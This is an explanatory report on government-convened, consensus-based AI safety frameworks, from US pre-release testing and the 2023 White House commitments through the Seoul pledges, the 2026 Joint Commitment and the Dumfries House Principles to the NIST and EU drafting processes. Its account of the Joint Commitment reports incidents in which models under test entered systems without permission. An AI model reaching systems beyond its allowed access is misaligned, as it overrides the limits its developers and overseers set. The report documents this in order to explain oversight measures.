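# Government-led, consensus-based safety frameworks for AI and how companies carry them out

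## What is a government-led, consensus-based AI safety framework?

A government-led, consensus-based AI safety framework is an agreed text that sets out what developers of advanced AI models should do to prevent serious harm. A government convenes the talks, and companies negotiate the wording or comment on it, sometimes alongside outside experts and civil society groups. These texts cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and severe risks such as help in making biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Some are one-page pledges, and others are detailed codes recognised in law.

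One American arrangement has most of the features of a government-led, consensus-based framework. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. All five companies take part voluntarily.

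This arrangement is government-led in that a public office runs the tests and the administration's policy shaped the terms. It is only partly a framework, because a framework tells each party what to do and when. The agreements settle who gets access to a model and at what stage, but NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as the result of a worrying test. Consensus is the hardest of the three to judge. Each company agreed with one office about its own models, and whether that counts as consensus depends on how the term is defined.

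### What consensus means in US standards policy

American law has used the word "consensus" with some precision for decades in the field of technical standards. A standard is an agreed way of making, testing or managing something, such as the shape of a plug or the steps of a security audit. Federal agencies used to write many of their own. The Department of Energy's guide *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* describes a policy, begun in the 1980s, that moved agencies from developing standards to using those developed by others. President Clinton signed the Act in March 1996. In section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995), the U.S. Congress told all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies". An agency may do otherwise if using them would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must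 then send the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies.

Section 12(d) does not define consensus. OMB does so in Circular A-119, an instruction to agencies that it last revised in 2016 under the title *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*. A body qualifies if its procedure has five attributes:

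- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the rules for taking part are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to study drafts and prepare objections, lets participants see each other's objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
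- Appeal: participants can take complaints about the procedure to an impartial hearing.
- Consensus proper: "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", after a fair and open consideration of objections.

The last attribute affects how strong the final text can be. Under this definition, a company that objects to a draft has a right to a hearing but can still be overruled. In a negotiated pledge, a company that objects can decline to sign, which gives the drafters a strong reason to soften the text until the company accepts it.

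The definition does not rule out government leadership. Where no suitable standard exists, OMB allows an agency to develop one itself using the same five principles. OMB also excludes institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard, so a company's statement of values would not qualify even if many people had discussed it.

A 2004 statute also uses these five attributes to define which standards bodies are exempt from the harshest form of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns conduct without asking whether it harmed competition. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute in which NSS, a company that tests security software, sued an industry group, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, which claimed the statute's protection. In June 2019 the Justice Department argued that the court should not dismiss NSS's claims yet, because whether the group qualified as a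 standards body was an open question of fact.

### How AI pledges measure up

Circular A-119 applies to technical standards, not AI pledges. It is still a useful benchmark because people often use the word "consensus" for AI texts that would not meet most of its criteria.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has general agreement of a kind, since its signatories agreed with one another, but it does badly on openness and balance. No consumer group, university or independent safety body signed it. Trump published the text already signed, and there is no public record of a comment period or an appeal process.

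The federal scheme for testing models before release is even harder to reconcile with the definition, because outsiders cannot read the procedure, and so it fails on openness and due process however good the testing is. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the document was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department also removed the section of its website describing the May agreements in the same month, without explanation.

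A public body can also become less balanced over time. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the November 2023 workshop that began the work of CAISI's predecessor. She asked that all the working groups address civil society's concerns, such as discrimination. Oduro (2025) recounts in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the group on society and technology instead became a group on safety and security, and that the office later became "industry's primary point of contact" in government. She writes as an advocate for the side that lost, but her description of the office's role matches the official public one.

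Consensus can also mean, more loosely, that separate texts come to resemble each other. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, part of the EU's Code of Practice and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. It found the same four measures in all nine: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. This is good evidence that the frameworks have converged, but little evidence of whether anyone outside industry and government had a fair hearing.

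### Company frameworks, thresholds and institutes

Most of these arrangements depend on the written safety framework on that list. A company safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a test goes badly. Companies may black out parts of the published version to protect commercial secrets.

Most such documents rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards or stop development or release. The developer picks a risk, for instance cyberattacks, and describes in advance the ability that would worry it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software without human help. It tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the developer must apply the measures it wrote down earlier, perhaps tighter access or better protection against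 theft of the model. Writing the threshold first makes the developer decide on its response before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

Capability thresholds are different from the size thresholds in many laws. CSIS notes that US bills often decide which developers they cover by the amount of computation used in training, or by cost or revenue. These size thresholds do not measure whether a model is dangerous.

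An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways of measuring their risks. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its core work of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks stayed much the same after the first name change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had no permanent basis in law, and Transformer pointed out in July that neither the federal government nor the companies had to act on its findings by law.

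The American centre is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published in La Nación in November 2026, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer had earlier reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it passes its findings to regulators and to the national cyber security agency. By November the American centre had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press in the same story, also published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. "Government-led" can therefore describe a technical body with some independence or an administration's political leadership,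 and the two may have different aims for a test.

### From self-regulation to binding rule

Agreed frameworks fall between rules that a company writes for itself and rules that a legislature writes and companies must obey. They include voluntary commitments (public promises to a government), recognised standards, and co-regulation, in which the law sets the aim and industry helps to write or apply the detailed rules.

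| Instrument and AI example | Who writes it | Who may join | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-regulation: OpenAI's own safety framework | The company | Nobody else | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Criticism; the company can also rewrite the text |
| Voluntary commitment: the Joint Commitment (2026) | The White House and the companies | Six companies signed | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company | No penalty under the text |
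| Recognised standard: ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems | Expert committees drawn from national standards bodies | Experts, through their national body; any organisation may adopt it | A certification body, if the company seeks a certificate | Loss of the certificate; more if a law or contract requires the standard |
| Co-regulation: the EU's Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts, with input from companies and civil society | Any provider of general-purpose AI models | The European Commission's AI Office | The company must show by other means that it meets the AI Act; the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |
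| Binding rule: California's S.B. 53 (2025) | The state legislature | Nobody joins; the law covers developers above its thresholds | State authorities; outside audit is optional | Civil penalties |

The Joint Commitment leaves companies a good deal of latitude that its row in the table does not show. The companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the text names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore keep the promise with checks of very different depth. CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* that Trump called the standards "morally binding".

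A company can face legal risk over a voluntary commitment even if the text sets no penalty for breaking it. After the congressional elections of November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. It told them to check that any promise is consistent with their duties under state and local law and with what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promises one thing in public and tells an investigator another has a problem largely regardless of how the pledge is worded.

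The categories also overlap. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which began as self-regulation, but the companies still write most of the content.

### Why governments proceed by agreement

Companies have much of the knowledge that a rule-maker would need. Testers can examine an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, only when the developer hands it over, and the developer's staff know best how they built it. This is a strong reason for governments to work closely with companies, but a weaker reason to let companies refuse, since a statute could also require them to hand over their models.

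Speed is a better argument for relying on voluntary agreement rather than legislation. In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. By June, the administration had set up a voluntary testing scheme. Few legislatures could have agreed on a definition of the problem in that time, and a testing method written into law might be out of date before the law took effect.

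Deadlock in Congress is another explanation, but only a partial one. Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, interviewed 49 industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff and analysed 150 AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress. They concluded that Congress lacked the political will and urgency to act, although its members increasingly understood the risks. They propose that government, industry and civil society write evaluation standards together and that independent firms audit against them. Deadlock in Congress did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing frontier AI bills. And in the case of Mythos, the White House considered a form of government review before release, then chose a voluntary scheme.

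In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) give the fullest defence of governing by agreement. They start by imagining an ideal regime that is democratically accountable, expert, precise, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. They argue that no real institution can be all of these at once, because the qualities conflict. Democratic procedure takes time, and detailed rules give clear guidance but go out of date quickly. The people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's, and those who best represent the public often lack expertise. It is more sensible to compare the options that exist, because rejecting an arrangement for falling short of the ideal is what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy.

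Mueller and Yoo prefer private consensus standards to traditional regulation and call them the most promising "second-best" solution, because companies can try out competing standards and keep the ones that work. Open committees also draw on people close to the technology, revise their standards faster than legislatures revise laws, and produce standards that are easy to apply across borders. Mueller and Yoo concede that these standards are not binding, that industry may capture the committees, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy. They think careful process design and government support can keep these drawbacks much smaller than the benefits.

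Their argument is a good answer to people who compare standards with perfection, but it has two limits. For reasons of space, they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and say less about combinations such as the EU's, where a code sits under a law. More importantly, their case depends on open processes with many kinds of participant. The Joint Commitment lacks such a process, so their argument gives no reason to favour a pledge that a president and six executives settle among themselves.

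### The case against rule by consent

Critics object in principle that public safety rules should not depend on the consent of those they restrain. A company that can refuse to sign can bargain over every clause, and a government that wants all the leading developers to sign will tend to settle for what the most reluctant one accepts. The people who would be harmed by an accident do not have that bargaining power. Car safety works differently, as the Associated Press story in La Nación points out. Federal officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards without needing manufacturers' agreement.

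Carvão and colleagues report that some of their industry contacts share part of this worry. These contacts privately acknowledged that voluntary commitments are not enough to prevent harmful uses of AI, though many industry leaders resisted prescriptive rules. The researchers also warn of decisions moving from public to private hands, and suggest rotating the leadership of standards bodies so that no single company dominates.

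Defenders of consensus-based frameworks can point out that industry also influences legislation. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. After fierce opposition, the signed version of New York's bill omitted a duty to use outside evaluators that early versions had included. California's legislators added a similar duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Industry's consent, or something close to it, therefore shaped these laws too. But influence over a bill ends when it passes. Illinois legislators kept an outside audit requirement in their bill, S.B. 315, and a developer cannot avoid that kind of duty by declining to sign.

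## What have AI companies promised governments since 2023?

AI companies have made their main safety promises in four texts: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, the Joint Commitment of September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. It is doubtful whether the last of these is a promise to a government. Governments have also signed texts with one another, starting with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but companies were not parties to that declaration.

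### The eight White House commitments

The Biden administration negotiated the first text in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 21 July 2023 seven companies agreed to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024 and brought the total to sixteen. The companies promised to:

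- test new models before release by having staff and outside experts attack them as an adversary would, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards;
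- give users a way to tell that sound or images came from AI, such as a watermark;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and which uses suit it;
- give priority to research on social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build advanced AI that helps with large public problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company runs a reward scheme or has published a report on its latest model. The promise to prioritize research is harder to check because priority is a matter of degree and the White House set no budget or target. The red-teaming promise was fairly specific about what to look for, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, but it didn't cover what a company should do with a bad result.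 A developer could find that its model gave useful help to a bomb-maker, report this and release the model anyway without breaking the promise as worded.

The two rounds of 2023 covered different models. In July, commitments that referred to particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. This threshold suited companies at or near the front of the field, but it would have meant very little for Stability AI or Salesforce, which were unlikely to overtake OpenAI and so might never have trained a model it covered. The September text therefore applied these commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so a new Cohere model that met this test was covered even if it was well behind GPT-4. Neither text covered products already on sale or gave a way to measure overall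 power.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. This made the promises temporary and reassured companies that they would not have to satisfy both a pledge and a similar law. The EU and California have since passed laws that overlap with parts of the list, but the wording does not specify whether a law in one place ends the promise everywhere. The clause also did not tie the commitments to the administration that negotiated them, so on paper they remained in effect after it left office in January 2025.

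The White House set no timetable and assigned no office to follow up. But the companies had agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days after the July signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

The next text addressed what a company should do when a test goes badly, which the White House list had left open. The answer came partly from the companies. Anthropic published a safety framework built on capability thresholds in September 2023. A month later, in the week before the Bletchley summit, the British government recommended the same approach to the whole industry under the name "responsible capability scaling". Several companies were already putting it into action, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

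Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Nine of them had already made the White House commitments. The other seven were mostly from outside North America: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and xAI from the United States. Four more companies joined later.

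The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Each company promised to assess the risks of such a model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and to describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

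This is the firmest promise in any of the four texts, but how strict it is depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. One developer might decide that a model is too dangerous once it gives a biology student meaningful help towards a weapon, while another might set the threshold at a model that could design a new pathogen alone. Both could keep the Seoul promise while releasing very different models. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but no outsider has a veto. The companies can also change their approach later if they are open about the change and their reasons.

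The signatories also repeated nearly all of the White House commitments, from red-teaming to watermarks, and described them as current best practice. So Naver and Zhipu took on promises that the White House had first negotiated with American firms.

The Seoul summit led to published company safety frameworks because companies agreed there to a specific document and deadline: to show how they were meeting their commitments, each would publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Checking whether a company had done so took little more than a look at its website. Writing a framework was also fairly easy, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs when the Seoul summit opened, and the other companies could follow their structure.

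By August 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models. Three of these frameworks came before the Seoul commitments and so cannot be attributed to them. The timing of the later ones is better evidence of the commitments' influence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and that cluster is hard to explain otherwise. But a deadline for publishing a framework does little to determine its contents.

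### The Joint Commitment's four layers

The Trump administration was at first reluctant to ask developers for anything similar. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the June 2026 order on voluntary testing gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, instead of the final 30, and that Trump put off signing because he feared slowing American companies down. The final version also said the scheme could not be read as a licensing requirement, and it left companies' internal safety work alone.

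The Joint Commitment of 29 September deals with that internal work. It followed incidents in which models under test reached systems they had no permission to enter. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Five chief executives or founders signed the commitment: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the White House and Seoul commitments.

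The signatories describe "four layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording:

- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
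- An internal team: the company gives a group of staff the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: an independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

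If a model starts probing an outside network during training, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out how the model got that far and whether the alarm went off in time, and the outside auditor should test the repaired system without relying on the team's word. If managers put off the repair because a launch is near, the board committee should hear about it from people who do not report only to those managers. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use versions of this arrangement, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

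The accord adds coverage of training to the 2023 commitments, whose red-teaming promise applied to public releases. But it is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that none of its four layers requires a company to set a danger threshold or hold back a model. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but Mondaq notes that the text does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious one. The accord does not repeat the promise that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all made in Seoul to stop in the extreme case, though it does not cancel it either.

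The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They committed to the 2026 steps whether or not a law requires them, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In 2023, the companies had expected their promises to lapse when regulation arrived.

The September text lacks auditor qualifications and a test of auditors' independence, as well as penalties, a named auditor and a testing method. It contains no metrics for deciding whether controls are "robust", no definition of a frontier model and no deadlines, and it assigns no agency to supervise the companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the text leaves open who will choose the auditors, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies need not publish the results. The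 public might therefore learn the results of an audit only from the company that paid for it.

The White House and the companies filled one of these gaps on 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place by that date, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the end of January to review compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditors is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The auditors could therefore influence the quality of the standards, or they could start with no settled standards to audit against.

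News reports disagree about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding, while a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls them official deadlines under a nonbinding accord. Semafor's description fits the facts better. LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date, so the dates are binding only in a loose sense.

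### A sound model or a restatement?

The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the Joint Commitment as a flexible alternative to regulation. Its argument depends largely on the promises being public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and did not conduct one, so the government might be able to enforce the accord without a new law. Cato also likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. After an accident, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

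Cato's case for enforcement has been stronger since December than it was in September, because it would be fairly easy to prove that a company had hired no auditor by December 31, but hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". Cato's claim that audits will reassure the public is less convincing, because the companies can keep the results to themselves.

Cato has its own doubts about the government's role. Some of the companies' duties are vague, and the government's powers are not described at all. Nobody has said which agency judges the controls, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the government could punish a company by other means, such as export controls. Cato thinks this gives the executive too much room to impose sanctions with little justification.

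Critics say the accord changes very little. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this case most fully. It notes that the text is 308 words long and argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some form of board oversight. It adds that the signatories had publicly asked for tougher measures that same month. Amodei had called for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

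Some of this criticism is overstated. AI Central says that the accord falls short of what each signatory had demanded, but gives examples only from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also objects that the text uses "should" throughout, although the closing lines say the companies "are committed to doing this".

Critics who say companies had already done everything in the accord are probably right about the safety teams but less clearly right about the audits. The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work, which means examining alarms, access rules and how staff respond to a warning. Outside evaluations usually test what a model can do, so a company could have commissioned many of them without ever having such an audit. The December agreement to "form" a team and "hire" an auditor also suggests that at least some signatories had work left to do, unless the White House was setting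 dates for things they had already finished.

AI Central also worries about competition. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the six signatories would have helped write rules they already met, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and auditors. Cato, which likes the accord, shares part of this concern because smaller companies had no say in the accord and a future developer that never signed would not be bound by it. A law could reduce the problem by exempting developers below a certain size, as some state laws do. The accord has no size threshold, but it imposes no costs on anyone who did not sign.

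### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity founded in 1958 to strengthen transatlantic relations, ran the discussions that followed. It published the resulting ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

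ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) describes all ten principles. Three are about restraint in building AI: developers should rigorously test abilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and individuals, companies and states should answer for the power they hold. Under another, people remain responsible for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom. The principles also call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly, taking account of the natural resources it uses. Two express hopes for more fulfilling work and for better education for young and disadvantaged people. Of the remaining two, one describes AI as an essential engine of human progress and the other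 applies the principles to the physical world as well as the digital one.

Even the testing principle, which comes closest to the earlier commitments, commits companies to much less. In Seoul, companies promised to say in advance what results would be intolerable and to stop if they could not reduce the risk. The Dumfries principle calls for rigorous testing but doesn't specify who should test, when, or what should follow a bad result. A company could honestly claim to follow it by continuing almost anything it already calls testing.

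LaCasse describes the legal force of the principles as unclear. The document's stated aim is to offer values and limits to guide decisions, not to prescribe a system of regulation, so it is best read as a shared statement of values with no legal force of its own.

The British government took part in the Dumfries process but did not lead it. Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was due to attend the September meeting and that government representatives were among those who worked on the text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the palace reception, according to LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. But the invitation came from the King, who is head of state and does not run the government. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* describes the monarchy's power as an ability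 to nudge politicians and business leaders behind the scenes. Il Foglio also found the government's own position on AI regulation unclear, so the principles can hardly have been a way of carrying out its policy. LaCasse's headline overstates the government's role by crediting the UK with securing the pledges.

The Dumfries process included more kinds of people than the Joint Commitment. ABC Color reports that universities and civil society organisations helped draft the text, and the expected guests in September included Paolo Benanti, a former adviser to the Vatican. But the talks after the September meeting were confidential, according to a Reuters report in French on Boursorama, *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*.

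### How the texts compare

The Seoul text is the most specific about when a company should stop, and the Joint Commitment is the most specific about who inside a company should check its work, so promises have not become steadily more precise since 2023. A company that has signed both has promised more than either text contains alone.

| Text | Who convened it and who signed | Precision | Scope | Follow-up |
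|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | US government; 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight promises, some easy to check; no danger thresholds | July round: models beyond the industry's best. September round: models beyond the company's own best | No timetable or supervising office; promises last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | British and South Korean governments; 16 companies, later 20 | A promise to stop in the extreme case, at thresholds each company sets | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | A published safety framework by February 2025 |
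| Joint Commitment (2026) | White House; six companies | Four layers of control; no measure of whether they are good enough | "Frontier models", undefined, in training and deployment | Regular company meetings; dates for the first steps added in December 2026 |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation; companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten broad principles | AI in general | No dates or checks among the ten principles |

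## How do governments bring companies and experts to an agreed text?

Governments have used three main procedures to produce an agreed text on AI safety. The US standards agency NIST used open consultation for its AI Risk Management Framework, writing the text itself and letting anyone comment on the drafts. The EU used mandated drafting for its Code of Practice. A law called for the code by a set date, and appointed experts wrote it with input from companies and others. The EU is using formal standards work for the technical standards that support its AI Act, with expert committees writing the drafts and national standards bodies voting on them.

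### Open consultation: the NIST framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress directed NIST to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and gave it two years. Congress described the contents only broadly and did not ask NIST to decide how much risk is acceptable. It asked for common definitions of qualities such as safety, fairness and explainability, methods for judging whether a system is trustworthy and for reducing its risks, and case studies. It also told NIST to draw on existing consensus standards and barred it from requiring particular products.

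NIST collected comments in rounds, and NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the dates:

- July 2021: NIST published a request for information, a notice inviting the public to answer a set of questions. It later extended the deadline to 15 September, and it summarised the answers for a three-day workshop in October.
- December 2021: NIST put out a concept paper that drew on the answers and the workshop.
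- March 2022: NIST released a first draft and held a second workshop. It asked commenters whether the draft covered AI risks in the right detail and was flexible enough to keep up with the technology, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022).
- August 2022: NIST released a second draft, along with part of a "playbook" of suggested actions. A third workshop followed in October.
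- 26 January 2023: NIST published version 1.0, less than four weeks after the two years ran out.

NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, and its staff decided which suggestions to accept. NIST describes the process as "consensus-driven", but nobody voted on the text and no commenter could block it.

A commenter's influence depended on persuasion, which takes staff time. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, sent NIST replacement wording for a passage on how the framework related to international standards. In its comments on the second draft, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, asked for the third time for more about what happens after a system goes into use. A small charity had the same right to comment but was less likely to have someone who could follow every round for 18 months. NIST published the comments,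 so anyone can compare a company's requests with the final text.

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. It governs by deciding who is responsible for the system and how much risk to accept. It maps by working out what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong, perhaps by turning down too many people from one neighbourhood. It measures by testing how often that happens. It manages by deciding whether to fix, restrict or drop the system, and by monitoring it afterwards. Governing applies at every stage of the bank's work on AI, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage.

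The framework doesn't set a limit on wrongful refusals, so the bank still has to choose its own. Leaving the limit out lets a hospital or a chatbot company use the same text, but it also means that two organisations can follow it carefully and accept very different levels of risk.

The White House, rather than the people who had commented on the framework, prompted NIST's current revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In February 2026, the American Bankers Association and eight other trade associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure because it provided a "common language" and companies had invested heavily in using it, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration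 to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported. These companies had no legal duty to follow the framework, but changing it would still cost them money.

In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, and no new version seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 text remains current. The overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists later additions to that text, including a 2024 profile, or adapted version, for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

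The agency also still holds open workshops. More than 400 people attended one in May 2026 on handling AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

### Mandated drafting: the Code of Practice

The EU's legislators left much of the detail on general-purpose AI to a later text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they added the concept late in the negotiations on the AI Act, so the provisions on it were rather underspecified. Article 56 of the Act told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to help develop codes of practice and have them ready by 2 May 2025. The Act's duties for model developers would apply from 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If there was no adequate code by then, the Commission could write common rules itself.

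The AI Office invited applications to take part and held an opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined, from AI companies, universities, civil society groups, and organisations representing authors and other copyright holders. They divided into four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing severe risks, one on technical measures to reduce those risks, and one on how companies should govern themselves.

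The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants could comment on drafts and speak at meetings but did not vote on the wording.

The experts published three drafts before the final text:

- The first, on 14 November 2024, was largely an outline with open questions. Participants had two weeks to comment.
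- The second, on 19 December, turned more of the outline into specific measures. The comment period ran over Christmas into mid-January.
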